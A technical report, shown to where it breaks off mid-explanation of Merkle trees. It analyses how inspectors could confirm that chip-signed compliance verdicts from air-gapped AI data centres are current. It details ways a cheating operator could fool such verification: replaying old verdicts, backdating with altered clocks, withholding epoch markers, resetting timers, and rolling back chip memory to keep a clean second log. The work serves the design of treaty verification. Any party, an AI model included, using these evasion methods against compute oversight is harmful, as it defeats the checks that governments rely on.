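# Proving that AI compliance reports from air-gapped facilities are current

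## Why a valid signature does not show when a verdict was made

Governments that agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI) will want to check on one another, and many proposals focus on AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run large models. The most advanced models need thousands of these chips, and only a few companies make them. One way to check is to have a chip report on its own work and sign the report with a cryptographic key that the chip's owner cannot access. A *verdict* is a device's signed statement that a chip or facility did or did not comply with a rule.

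The signature on a verdict shows which device made it and that nobody has altered it since, but not when the device made it. On a connected machine this hardly matters, because the checking party can send a random number over the network and ask for it back, signed, within seconds. A facility behind an *air gap* has no network connection to the outside world, so months may pass between the signing of a verdict and a foreign inspector seeing it, and an operator with something to hide can exploit the delay. The doubt about timing remains even if the key is genuine and has never left the chip.

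### Why inspectors would depend on signed verdicts

Owners of secret or valuable AI systems have good reasons to disconnect them. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI on grounds of data sovereignty, security and privacy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, sets out how an AI company could withstand the most capable state hackers. It would extend air-gapping to commercial laboratories by putting the training and internal use of a company's most important models on a network with no external connections. An agreement that did not cover disconnected facilities could miss some of the computing power that matters most.

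A draft treaty shows how this difficulty would arise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility under continuous on-site verification, using methods such as in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and on-chip mechanisms. Article VII allows exceptions because militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. More sensitive facilities might rely more on technical or automated verification and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

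The exception fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. Scher and colleagues think that current technology probably contains flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass remote monitoring. Until the technology matures, which they suppose may take two to five more years, chips must either be monitored on site or stay off. The facilities with the fewest inspectors would therefore depend most on the least mature methods. The draft also requires an operator to power down any chips for which the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance, and a verdict that nobody can date might well not provide it.

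A government could build its AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, so that it could let inspectors in with less risk to military secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. Separate sites would therefore reduce the problem considerably, but they would not help where the accelerators' work is itself the secret.

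All of this is preparation for future agreements, since no international agreement in force in December 2026 appears to require chips to sign verdicts of this kind. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, Ansari placed international proposals on computing power at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Ansari also found that the domestic approaches of the European Union, the United States and Britain had relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Scher and colleagues say outright that the political will for their treaty is lacking.

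### An example facility, and what its chips sign

A classified, air-gapped data center might have 10,000 AI accelerators, each of which signs one verdict a day on whether it has taken part in a banned training run. If inspectors visit every 90 days, 900,000 verdicts accumulate between visits. The state that runs the data center is the *operator*, and it may want to cheat. The inspectors work for the *verifier*, which checks the verdicts and does not trust the operator. Each accelerator is an *attester*, a device that produces signed reports.

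The numbers are invented but plausible. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the verifier may be able to find the facility without being told about it. Their draft also contains a 90-day interval, but it is the deadline for updating each country's register of chips, not a schedule for visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are always present. The example uses periodic inspections, where it is hardest to show when a verdict was made.

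A *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file produces a quite different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A party can therefore hand over a hash as a *commitment*, which fixes the content of a record without revealing it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which the operator keeps the confidential evidence of what ran on its machines and gives the verifier only signed hashes of it. The verifier can later pick some of the evidence at random and require the operator to submit it to a secure environment for evaluation. A single 32-byte hash could cover all 900,000 verdicts in the example.

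A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The chip holds a secret key *sk*, and anyone may have the matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the chip computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*),

and anyone can then compute

Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ),

which comes out true or false. The check has three inputs, and time is not among them. If it comes out true in March, it comes out true in June. Writing the date into *m* helps less than one might expect, because the signature then proves only that the chip signed a message with that date in it. The date is as good as the clock that supplied it, and the operator has had the clock in its building for 90 days. What the verifier would like is a *trusted clock*, one whose reading the operator cannot change without detection.

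*Attestation* is a device's signed report on its own identity, software and state. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerator chips to measure their software at startup and sign the measurements with a hardware-protected key, so that a remote party can check them without trusting the host computer. A verdict depends on attestation because a chip with altered firmware might sign anything. But the measurements do not depend on the date, so a chip that loads the same firmware on two different days produces the same measurements on both.

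Freshness, the assurance that a device made its report within a stated recent period, has to come from something other than the signature. A *nonce* is an unpredictable value that the verifier uses once. A report that contains the nonce must have been made after it, which gives an *earliest-time bound*, proof that a record did not exist before a given moment. A *latest-time bound* is proof that a record was not made after a given moment. The simplest way to get one is for the verifier to hold the record or a commitment to it. If the verifier has either on day 30, the record existed by day 30. A *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can only increase, shows that report 45 came after report 44, but not when either was made or how much time passed between them.

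### Four ways a true signature can mislead

The simplest trick is *replay*, which means presenting an old verdict as new. For example, one of the 10,000 chips might follow the rules through day 10 and sign a true verdict that day. The operator saves a copy, uses the chip for a banned training run on day 11, and on day 90 presents the saved verdict as the chip's current state. The signature is still valid. A duplicate in the verifier's files would expose the operator, but only if the verifier had already received that verdict, and behind an air gap it probably has not. It would be more useful to check whether the verdict lacks a nonce that the inspectors brought on day 90, or has a counter value no higher than one the verifier already has. A verdict listing firmware that the chip had since replaced would also expose the operator.

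Even if the inspectors bring a nonce, the chip examines its workload and signs the result in separate operations, and the nonce may enter only at the signing. The chip could examine its workload on day 10, store the word "compliant", and on day 90 sign that word together with the nonce. This is a *new signature on an old finding*, because the finding is already eighty days old when the chip signs it. Ordinary attestation does much the same thing when a chip that started up on day 1 answers a challenge on day 90 with its start-up measurements. A power record showing the chip under heavy load on day 50 would reveal that the finding was out of date. A second examination, begun after the nonce arrived, might also reveal this if its result differed.

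In a *backdated record*, the date is false. The inspectors ask for the verdict of day 30, when the chip was busy with the banned run. On day 89, with the run over and its traces gone, the operator winds the chip's clock back and has it sign a clean verdict for day 30. A nonce from the inspectors' previous visit, on day 0, doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the verdict was signed after day 0. The verifier has no latest-time bound. It might still catch an anachronism, such as a reference to firmware that the manufacturer released on day 60. The counter could also help, if the reading for "day 30" fell between those of days 88 and 90. The best safeguard would be a commitment to the chip's records that had reached the verifier on day 31, since a verdict written later could not match it.

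A *missing record* is the hardest of the four to detect, because everything the inspectors receive may be genuine, true and correctly dated. If the chip signs a verdict of non-compliance on day 45 and the operator deletes it, the inspectors can notice that they have 899,999 verdicts instead of 900,000, or that the chip's counter jumps from 44 to 46. If the operator instead deletes every verdict from day 45 onward, the remaining sequence has no gap, and the inspectors can detect the loss only if they know what the chip's counter or the total number of verdicts should be by now. Even a visible gap may have an innocent cause, since chips fail and facilities lose power. A rule from Scher and colleagues would help, though they wrote it for another purpose. It counts a broken chip as a working one until the coalition's technical body has arranged certification of the chip's destruction. A chip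 that stopped producing verdicts would therefore stay on the register, and the operator would still have to account for it.

### What can enter the facility and what can leave

Every remedy so far requires data to cross the air gap. Nonces go in, while verdicts and commitments come out, and a facility may treat inbound and outbound transfers very differently.

The simplest device for separating a public machine from a private one is a *data diode*, a link that physically lets data pass in only one direction. The prototype in *Grokya* (2016) joined two Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers, with a shared ground connection and a wire from the public machine's transmitting pin to the private machine's receiving pin. There was no return wire. In theory, software on the two machines could still have swapped the roles of the pins and reversed the flow, so the next version added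 a chip to the line that physically prevented this.

The right direction for a diode depends on what its owner fears. The industrial diodes in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) point outward, so that measurements can reach a wider group of users while the plant stays isolated from anyone who might tamper with it. A site whose main concern is secrecy has reason to do the opposite and let data in but not out, as the Grokya prototype did. This is the reason to think that a classified facility would accept a nonce more readily than release a verdict.

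Both worries apply to an AI data center, and the standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted addresses them. All data from outside goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic tools there screen it for content meant to corrupt or manipulate AI models, and human reviewers handle what the tools flag. Hardware also limits the rate at which data can leave the enclaves that hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rather than blocking it entirely as an inward-only diode would. The limit works because models are far larger than the outputs that need to leave, and a 32-byte commitment would use very little of the allowance. However, the enclaves sit inside a network that has no external connection of its own, so the commitment would still need another way out of the facility.

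A security officer cannot assume that a value is safe just because it is small. A hash looks like random bytes, and so does a secret encryption key, which may also be 32 bytes long, but the operator can recompute the hash from its own records before releasing it. The operator cannot check an incoming nonce this way, but it can require a fixed length and make sure that no machine treats the value as an instruction.

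RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers only weak support for the idea that secure sites take data in more easily than they let it out. It proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models under threat from the most advanced states, with strict partitioning, one-way data diodes, fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND's published summary does not give the direction of the diodes. Running a model means taking in questions and returning answers, so a site with inward diodes would also need outward ones or some other route for the answers. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the idea. Its slides on protecting an AI data center from state attackers call for no networking, intermittent and delay-tolerant operation, few people on site, and restricted physical inputs, which would include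 an inspector's box of nonces.

A treaty might allow even less data to leave the facility. The article on training in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bars inspectors from removing electronic storage devices or data from a training facility. Read literally, the clause would stop an inspector from leaving with the 900,000 verdicts, or even with a single hash copied onto paper as 64 characters. A treaty that relied on signed verdicts would need an exception.

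If the asymmetry does hold, the verifier can determine the earliest time a verdict could have been made more precisely than the latest. Suppose the example facility accepts a new nonce every day but releases nothing until the inspectors come on day 90. A verdict containing the nonce from day 30 cannot have been made before then, so the operator can no longer substitute a verdict from day 10. But the verifier receives every verdict since the last visit on day 90, so it can conclude only that each was made by that day. The operator could save the nonce from day 30 and have the chip sign a verdict containing it on day 89.

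## Protocol analysis: what nonces, timestamps and epoch markers prove

Network engineers have long needed to tell a recent report from a recording of an old one. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a general design for remote attestation, describes three ways to learn when a device made a report: timestamps, nonces and epoch markers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. The RFC's examples assume a working network, and none involves a courier. But the arithmetic is the same whether a message takes three days or a fraction of a second, so we can use it to work out how much an air gap weakens each method.

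Freshness in this design is a matter of degree. A device's state may change just after it signs, so no method can prove that a report is still true when somebody reads it. The verifier can only set a *threshold*, the maximum age it will accept, and check the report's age against it. This check involves four moments, and Birkholz and colleagues give each a two-letter name and keep track of whose clock measured it.

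| Name | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| VG ("value generated") | The chip makes its finding, such as "no banned training today" | Chip's |
| NS ("nonce sent") | The verifier sends a nonce | Verifier's |
| EG ("evidence generation") | The chip signs a report containing the finding | Chip's |
| RG ("result generation") | The verifier appraises the report | Verifier's |

An inspector would most like to know RG − VG, the age of the finding when the verifier appraises it, but the two times come from different clocks, one of which is in the operator's building.

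### Timestamps

The timestamp method needs only one message. The chip makes its finding, reads its clock, puts the time EG into the report and signs the whole thing. The report travels to the verifier, which reads its own clock and checks that

RG − EG < threshold.

The threshold has to allow for the largest permitted difference between the two clocks. If a report takes three days to arrive and the clocks may differ by an hour, a threshold below three days and one hour could reject an honest report. The chip can also record the time of the finding itself. A verifier that trusts this second timestamp can directly check that the finding's age, RG − VG, is below the threshold.

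The check suits a network deciding whether to admit a machine now better than it suits an inspector with a 90-day backlog. In the example facility, the verdict for day 30 is 60 days old when the inspectors collect it on day 90, so it would fail any short threshold even if everyone had behaved perfectly. The inspectors would do better to compare EG with the day the verdict is supposed to cover. If they can trust the clock, they can learn both the earliest and the latest time at which the chip could have signed without anything leaving the facility before day 90, which neither nonces nor epoch markers alone would allow.

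Again, the clock may not be trustworthy. An operator who can set it can postdate verdicts as well as backdate them. A clean verdict signed on day 10 with the clock set to day 90 will appear new on day 90. The inequality also accepts reports dated in the future. A report stamped day 95 and appraised on day 90 has an age of minus five days, which is below any positive threshold. The verifier should therefore also set a lower limit on age, rejecting reports dated further into the future than clock error could explain.

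Birkholz and colleagues say that many trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a processor meant to run code safely on a hostile machine, have no clock inside them, and the code they run cannot rely on the clock outside. If a device does have a good clock, the verifier generally learns this from an *endorsement* (a statement by a party such as the manufacturer) and from information on how the device synchronizes its time. A disconnected facility must either bring in a time signal that the operator cannot alter or let the clock run uncorrected and accept the error that builds up.

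### Nonces

With a nonce, the verifier does all the timekeeping. It generates an unpredictable value, records the time NS and sends the value to the chip. The chip puts the nonce in its report and signs. When the report comes back, the verifier confirms that the signature is valid and the nonce is the one it sent, and then checks that

RG − NS < threshold.

NS and RG both come from the verifier's clock, so the method works even if the chip's clock is wrong or missing. Since EG must come after NS, the signature must be younger than RG − NS. The verifier learns this upper limit but not the signature's exact age. The method requires the verifier to remember each nonce, and a message has to enter the facility before the report can leave.

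The argument fails if the operator can guess the nonce, because it could then have the chip sign the answer in advance, while the chip was still compliant. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft on supplying nonces to devices that request certificates, allows nonces of 8 to 64 bytes. Even an 8-byte nonce is hard to guess if it is truly random, because it has about 18 billion billion possible values. A chip that signed 1,000 guesses a second for 90 days would produce about 7.8 billion reports, giving the operator roughly a one in two billion chance of having the right one.

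A more serious limitation is that a nonce proves only that the signature is recent, so a new signature can cover an old finding. Tschofenig and colleagues give the example of a device's bootloader (the software that starts the operating system), whose measurement changes when somebody updates the bootloader, not when a new nonce arrives. This is harmless for a bootloader, because its old measurement may well still be correct, but dangerous for a statement about what a chip has been computing.

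Birkholz and colleagues correct for this by having the chip report how long it held the finding before signing. The verifier then checks that

(RG − NS) + (EG − VG) < threshold.

This works because the finding's true age is the time from finding to signature, EG − VG, plus the time from signature to appraisal. The chip reports the first part, and the second is shorter than RG − NS, so (EG − VG) + (RG − NS) is an upper limit on the finding's age. The two clocks must run at about the right speed, but they don't have to agree on the date, because each measures only an interval.

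In the earlier example of this trick, the chip stored its finding on day 10 and signed it on day 90. If the verifier appraises the answer three days after sending the nonce, the simple check gives an age of three days. The corrected check gives 3 + 80 = 83 days, so a verifier with any reasonable threshold would reject the report.

But the 80-day figure comes from the chip, and the nonce is no evidence for it. The verifier has to trust the chip's firmware and timer to report it correctly. The timer may be unreliable, since some devices count time only from when they were last switched on. Suppose the operator switches the chip on at day 0, and the chip makes its finding when the timer reads 10 days. The operator restarts the chip on day 79 and has it sign on day 90, when the timer reads 11 days. Subtracting the two readings makes the finding look one day old when it is 80 days old. A safe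 design would have to record restarts too, or refuse to sign findings made before the latest restart.

A value may have existed for some time before the chip received it, but Birkholz and colleagues count its age from when the chip made its own copy. A chip that copies yesterday's workload summary from the host computer and signs it immediately could therefore report an age of zero. For the corrected sum to be of much use in an AI agreement, the chip would have to examine its workload itself and start the timer when the examination began.

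### Sending the nonce by courier

Suppose the verifier of the example facility generates a nonce at its headquarters on day 0 and gives it to a courier. The courier reaches the facility on day 1. The operator's staff screen the value and pass it to a chip, which signs a report containing it. The courier leaves on day 2, and the verifier appraises the report on day 3. The check gives

RG − NS = 3 − 0 = 3 days.

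The report passes a four-day threshold, but a two-day threshold would reject every report that arrived this way, including honest ones. If the chip's finding summarizes the 24 hours before the signature, the corrected sum is 3 + 1 = 4 days. Strictly, that report fails a four-day threshold, so the verifier would need to allow slightly more than four days.

A faster chip would not shorten the three-day limit. RG − NS covers the outward journey, the time at the facility and the return journey, and the verifier observes only the beginning and the end. The operator might have learned the nonce early, perhaps by bribing the courier, and had the chip sign within an hour of the nonce's creation. That would leave almost three days for banned training before the verifier read the report. The verifier would receive the same report if the chip had signed just before the courier left the facility, so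 any limit below three days might be wrong.

Sending more couriers would cover more days without making any single report fresher. If one left headquarters every morning, the verifier would eventually receive a report every day, but each could still be three days old. Under the 90-day schedule, the courier's nonce can show that one report per chip is recent, but it does almost nothing for the other 89. If a verdict for day 30 contained the nonce from day 0 and reached the verifier on day 90, the nonce would prove only that the verdict was at most 90 days old.

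The courier would have little nonce data to carry. Tschofenig and colleagues describe devices in which one lead component receives a nonce and passes it to the others, or gives them values derived from it by a fixed rule. A single value of at most 64 bytes could therefore serve all 10,000 chips, provided each signed report identifies the chip that made it. Otherwise the operator might present one compliant chip's report as another's. Their draft also lets the issuer specify how many seconds a nonce remains valid. A short period would suit most networks, but the courier's nonce would need to remain valid for at least 259,200 seconds (three days).

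### Issuing the nonce on site

An inspector inside the facility can date the signature much more precisely. Suppose she generates a nonce there at 10:00, gives it to the chip and receives the signed report at 10:05. The chip must have signed during those five minutes. The verifier may not see the report until day 3, when the signature will be about three days old, but it will still know when the chip signed to within five minutes. The inspector's note of when she received the report sets the latest possible signing time, which the courier could not establish.

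She must bring her own source of randomness, since the operator might know in advance what its own equipment will produce. She also needs a watch that the operator has not adjusted, and she has to keep the report or a hash of it. The verifier has to trust her notes. A courier who kept the nonce sealed until arrival and recorded when it was opened and answered would do the same job, so the courier's limit depends on how far the verifier trusts the courier as well as on distance. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar possibility for networks, where a party that relays the verifier's nonce can note the time on its own clock and use it to judge the freshness of the eventual result.

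The inspector's visit can also make later timestamps more useful. Birkholz and colleagues suggest a hybrid for devices whose clocks are tamper-proof but not set to the right time. One nonce exchange establishes the difference between the device's clock and the verifier's, and the device uses ordinary timestamps after that. If the inspector presents a nonce at 10:00 and receives a report at 10:05 in which the chip's timer reads 5,000,000 seconds, the chip took that reading between 10:00 and 10:05. A verdict stamped 5,086,400 therefore dates from between 10:00 and 10:05 the next day, give or take any clock error. If the nonce had come by courier, the uncertainty would be three days instead of five minutes.

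A second exchange on day 90 would check the clock. The timer should have advanced by 7,776,000 seconds, and a very different number would suggest that the operator had stopped it or changed its speed. A correct number would be weaker evidence that the timer had run steadily, because an operator able to slow it for ten days could perhaps speed it up for the next ten, making the total right but leaving many of the timestamps in between wrong.

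### Epoch markers

Epoch markers can cover the days between visits without a separate exchange for each report. A distributor sends a new marker at intervals to both the chips and the verifier. Each chip includes the latest marker in its reports, and the verifier accepts a report if that marker matches the current one it has received or a sufficiently recent one. The chip can add EG − VG, the time it held the finding, just as with a nonce. Only the distributor needs a clock. The verifier doesn't have to store a nonce for every chip, because thousands of reports can share one marker.

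The IETF is now turning the idea into a standard. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) calls the distributor an Epoch Bell and requires it to sign every marker. The July 2026 version is still a draft, due to expire on 4 January 2027 unless the group replaces or adopts it. The markers it allows include ordinary times, tokens from existing time-stamping services, arbitrary strings called epoch ticks, and numbers that increase with each marker.

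The operator of an air-gapped facility can easily predict tomorrow's date or the next number in a sequence, so a report containing only one of these might have been signed early. Including the Bell's signature, or a hash of it, in the report prevents this, because the operator cannot produce the signature before the Bell does. An unpredictable tick gives the same protection without a signature, as long as it stays secret until its day.

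For long delays, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues suggest giving devices a list of ticks in advance. Each report uses the next tick, and the verifier tracks each device's position on the list. This would suit a facility that inspectors visit every 90 days, since they could leave 90 ticks on day 0. But an operator who could read the list could have the chip sign all 90 verdicts on day 0, so the ticks would show the order of the verdicts but little about their dates. To prevent this, the verifier would have to deliver the ticks one at a time, or lock the list inside a chip that released each tick on the right day, which again requires a trusted clock.

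A verifier also has to decide how many old markers to accept. In the courier example, a marker takes a day to go in and a report takes up to two days to come out, so the acceptance window must cover at least three days. That is about three markers if the Bell issues them daily, or 72 if it issues them hourly. Hourly markers give a more precise earliest time for when a report could have been made, but the window must still cover three days. Too short a window rejects honest reports, while Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues warn that too long a window lets a device make a report while it is in a good state and release it later, when the marker is still acceptable. If a facility releases nothing for 90 days, its oldest reports need a 90-day window.

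### What delayed markers can hide

At a military data center, epoch markers reach the devices through the operator. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues list two attacks possible from that position: altering markers to keep everyone in one period forever, which they describe as effectively freezing time, and dropping markers to leave a single device stuck in the past. Signatures on the markers deal with alteration, and numbering can reveal gaps or a changed order. Delay is harder to counter, because late markers are still genuine and in sequence, and a device without its own clock has nothing to check their arrival time against.

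They warn that a delay can make a verifier accept old evidence as fresh after the device has been compromised. This can happen only if the markers reach the verifier late. A treaty might, for instance, place an automatic checking machine inside the facility and let the operator's network deliver its markers. On day 10, a chip signs a clean report containing marker 10. The operator then withholds all later markers from the checking machine and starts a banned training run. On day 50, the machine's latest marker is still number 10, so it accepts the clean report as current. An outside verifier that issued the markers itself would not accept the report, because it would know that the current marker was number 50.

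An outside verifier collecting old reports has the opposite problem, because the operator can save up markers just as it could save a daily nonce. The operator can withhold markers 30 to 90 from a chip, finish the banned run, remove the evidence, and then give the chip all 61 markers on day 90. The chip can then sign 61 clean verdicts in order within minutes. Programming the chip to refuse any marker lower than the last one would not prevent this, because the markers still arrive in ascending order. A trustworthy timer inside the chip would expose the trick by recording that the "daily" verdicts were seconds apart.

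Adding an ordinary nonce helps with some of this. In one arrangement that Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues describe, the device passes the verifier's nonce to the Bell, which returns a marker containing it. A chip behind an air gap cannot use this arrangement because it cannot contact the Bell. In the other arrangement, the device puts the nonce and the marker side by side in its report, and its signature binds them together. An inspector who supplied a nonce on day 90 could confirm that the answer in front of her was new, but she could not use the nonce to determine when the chip had signed the previous 89 verdicts.

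If epoch markers come at regular times, an outsider who sees the operator's reports may be able to work out which ones belong to the same period and how often particular operations happen, even when the rest of each report is encrypted. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues suggest varying the time between markers and, when markers are numbered, the size of the step from one number to the next. The verifier would then need to allow for the variation in its acceptance window, so it would date some reports less precisely. That loss of precision might be reasonable for a classified site, though the site could also limit what outsiders learn by keeping the reports out of their sight.

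### Replay in the early literature

These difficulties predate attestation. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) uses the word "nonce" and explains that it means "used only once". Needham and Schroeder wanted two computers to agree on a secret key for a conversation with the help of a central server, even if an intruder could copy, alter and replay every message. The first computer sends the server a nonce with its request, and the server returns the nonce encrypted together with the new key. Without the nonce, an intruder could substitute a recorded reply and make the computer reuse an old key. Needham and Schroeder chose nonces partly because timestamps would have needed a reliable source of time across the network.

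The second computer is in a weaker position in their protocol because it receives the key in an encrypted message from the first computer and cannot tell whether that message is a recording. It therefore encrypts its own nonce with the key and waits for the nonce minus one in reply. *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) describes how an intruder who has obtained an old conversation key can replay the message that delivered it, receive the second computer's nonce and answer correctly. The correct answer proves that somebody knows the key now, but not how old the key is. A new signature on an old finding and a fresh nonce has the same flaw, because it does not prove how old the finding is.

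Denning and Sacco proposed solving this by putting timestamps in the messages that delivered keys, which also removed the need for the two-step exchange of nonces. Needham and Schroeder, writing with Gifford, responded to the criticism in *Authentication Revisited*. They accepted that an enemy with a stolen key and a copied message could impersonate someone indefinitely, and discussed a remedy. By 1993, according to Neuman and Stubblebine's *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, most authentication services in practical use relied on timestamps, including Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in to networks. The protocol in *A key distribution protocol using event markers* instead aimed to prevent the replay of old keys without requiring participants to keep absolute time, and today's epoch markers share that aim.

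Electronic mail is the closest of these early cases to an air-gapped facility, because the sender may be gone by the time a message arrives, and so unable to answer a nonce. For mail, Needham and Schroeder dropped their objection to timestamps. The recipient records the source and timestamp of each message, and rejects any message that is already recorded or is older than an interval *T*. This interval has to be long enough to cover both the difference between clocks and the time in transit. The recipient can delete entries older than *T*, because the age check would reject any repeat of those messages.

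The method works for the example facility, but the interval becomes very long. With visits every 90 days, *T* must be at least 90 days plus clock error, and the register would hold about 900,000 entries. The method would catch an operator who submitted the same verdict twice, but not one who had a verdict signed early or late with a false timestamp. This is because Needham and Schroeder assumed a sender who wanted to be believed and had no reason to falsify its own clock, whereas in the facility the operator under inspection controls the clock.

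### What each method needs

The table applies each method to the example facility. "Signature" means the time when the chip signed, which may be much later than when it made its finding.

| Method | What must enter | What must leave | What the verifier must trust | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Nothing after the clock is set, or an occasional time signal | The verdict, at any time | The chip's clock for the whole period between visits | Date of the signature, within clock error |
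| Nonce by courier | One unpredictable value for each check | The signed report, on the return journey | Its own clock and the secrecy of the nonce before dispatch | Signature is no older than the round trip |
| Nonce issued on site | An inspector with her own nonce and watch | Her notes, with the report or its hash | The inspector | Date of the signature, to within minutes |
| Epoch marker | A new marker each period, delivered on time | The verdict, at any time | The issuer of the markers and its key | Signature came after the marker and before collection |
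| Age of the finding, added to any of these | Nothing more | The time between finding and signature, inside the report | The chip's firmware and timer | Greatest possible age of the finding |

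## Protocol analysis: one-way attestation and logs that inspectors carry out

An inspector who brings a nonce on day 90 can use it to date one new report from each chip, but not the verdicts the facility stored over the previous 89 days. A *store-and-forward log* is a sequence of signed records that stays on site until someone carries it, or a commitment to it, to the verifier. If the chip links each record to the one before, the operator can't change a verdict without breaking the links that follow, and the verifier can date many records from the few values that cross the air gap.

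### Building the log

Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in the example facility writes a record every hour instead of once a day, which leaves less time between examinations. A chip then writes 2,160 records between visits, and record 720 falls at the end of day 30. The chip makes that record in five steps:

1. It examines its workload and writes down the finding, *m*.
2. It adds the sequence number, 720.
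3. It adds *v*, the last value that reached it from outside, such as a nonce.
4. It adds the hash of record 719.
5. It hashes all of this and signs the result.

In symbols,

*h*₇₂₀ = H(720, *m*₇₂₀, *v*₇₂₀, *h*₇₁₉)

σ₇₂₀ = Sign(*sk*, *h*₇₂₀).

The chip keeps *h*₇₂₀ for use in record 721 and passes the record itself to the operator for storage. The operator may therefore hold a record for up to 90 days before anyone else sees it.

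If the operator changes the finding in record 720 from "non-compliant" to "compliant", the record's hash changes and its signature no longer matches. To make the log consistent again, the operator would have to get the chip to re-sign all 1,441 records from 720 to 2,160, because each record contains the hash of the one before it.

If the operator deletes record 720, record 721 still contains the hash of a record that the operator cannot produce. Swapping two records breaks the links on either side of them. The hashes alone would expose both changes, but the verifier can use the sequence numbers to work out how many records are missing and how many to expect. A chip that ran for the full 90 days should have reached about record 2,160.

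A linked log, like a set of unlinked verdicts, doesn't show whether its final records are missing. If the operator discards everything from record 1,080 onward, inspectors can detect this on day 90 by having the chip sign their nonce together with its latest sequence number and hash. When the chip signs for record 2,160, the operator has to produce every record up to that one. This works only if the chip's memory still holds the right number. An operator who could restore the memory to a copy saved on day 45 would have a chip that signed for record 1,079. The log would then be 1,081 records short, and the operator would have to claim that the chip had been off for half the period.

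A cleverer operator would keep two logs. It would save a copy of the chip's memory after record 1,079, carry out the banned training run and let the chip record it. Then it would restore the saved copy and have the chip write clean records from 1,080 onward. Both logs continue from the same hash, and every signature in them is valid. A chip working as intended signs only one record with each number, so anyone who held both versions of record 1,080 could prove the cheating. But the operator will show the inspectors only the clean version. To prevent this, the chip needs stored state that the operator cannot roll back, such as a monotonic hardware counter.

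### Earliest and latest times

Sequence numbers and hashes put the records in order, but only contact with the outside can date them. Let *t* be the time when the chip made a record. Suppose the record contains an unpredictable value that the verifier generated at time *a*, and that the verifier received a commitment to the record at time *b*. The value gives an earliest-time bound and the commitment gives a latest-time bound, so

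*a* < *t* < *b*.

The hash links extend both bounds to other records. Record 721 contains record 720's hash, so the chip must have made it after record 720. An outside value in record 720 therefore also sets an earliest time for every later record. Record 720's hash depends on all the records before it, so a commitment to record 720 also sets a latest time for records 1 to 719. In general, a record's earliest time comes from the newest outside value at or before its place in the log, and its latest time comes from the first commitment that covers it.

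Incoming values therefore stop the facility from replaying old records, and outgoing commitments stop it from backdating new ones. The more often each crosses the air gap, the more closely the verifier can date record 720, which the chip should have written at the end of day 30.

| What crosses the air gap | Earliest time | Latest time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce in on day 0, log out on day 90 | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
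| New value in every day, log out on day 90 | Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days |
| Nonce in on day 0, hash out every day | Day 0 | Day 31 | 31 days |
| Value in and hash out every week | Day 28 | Day 35 | 7 days |
| Value in and hash out every day | Day 30 | Day 31 | 1 day |

If nonces arrive daily but nothing leaves before day 90, the verifier can date the last records to within about a day but can barely date the first ones, and the average uncertainty is about 45 days. If hashes leave daily but only one nonce ever arrives, the verifier can date the early records more precisely than the later ones.

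If values only come into the facility, the operator can hold them back until the banned run is over, as it could with epoch markers. If hashes only go out, it can instead have the chip write 90 days of clean records on day 0, while the chip is still compliant, and release one hash a day. A chip that wrote its records strictly by its own timer would resist both kinds of cheating, but the verifier would then have to trust the timer.

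Even with daily traffic in both directions, an operator who can roll back the chip's memory can still use the two-log trick. The operator could have the chip write both the true records and the clean ones within the same day, then commit to the clean ones that evening. The commitment forces the operator to choose a log by the end of the day but doesn't reveal the discarded one.

Sending a hash daily also lets the verifier notice within a day if the hashes stop. Under the 90-day schedule, the verifier might not learn until the next visit that a chip had stopped reporting. But noticing sooner doesn't oblige a state to resume sending hashes, and the state can also withhold the records themselves, as Iran did with recordings from nuclear inspectors' cameras.

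### Reducing the log to one hash

The full log is not especially large. Ten thousand chips writing 24 records a day for 90 days produce

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21,600,000 records.

At 200 bytes each, the log entries come to about 4.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Each entry has room for a 64-byte signature, a 32-byte hash, a 32-byte outside value, and 72 bytes for the finding, the sequence number, the chip's identity and a timer reading. The difficulty is persuading a security officer to let that much data leave a classified building, perhaps in daily installments.

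A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, reduces what has to leave to a single hash. With four records, the operator hashes each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₄, and then hashes the results in pairs:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

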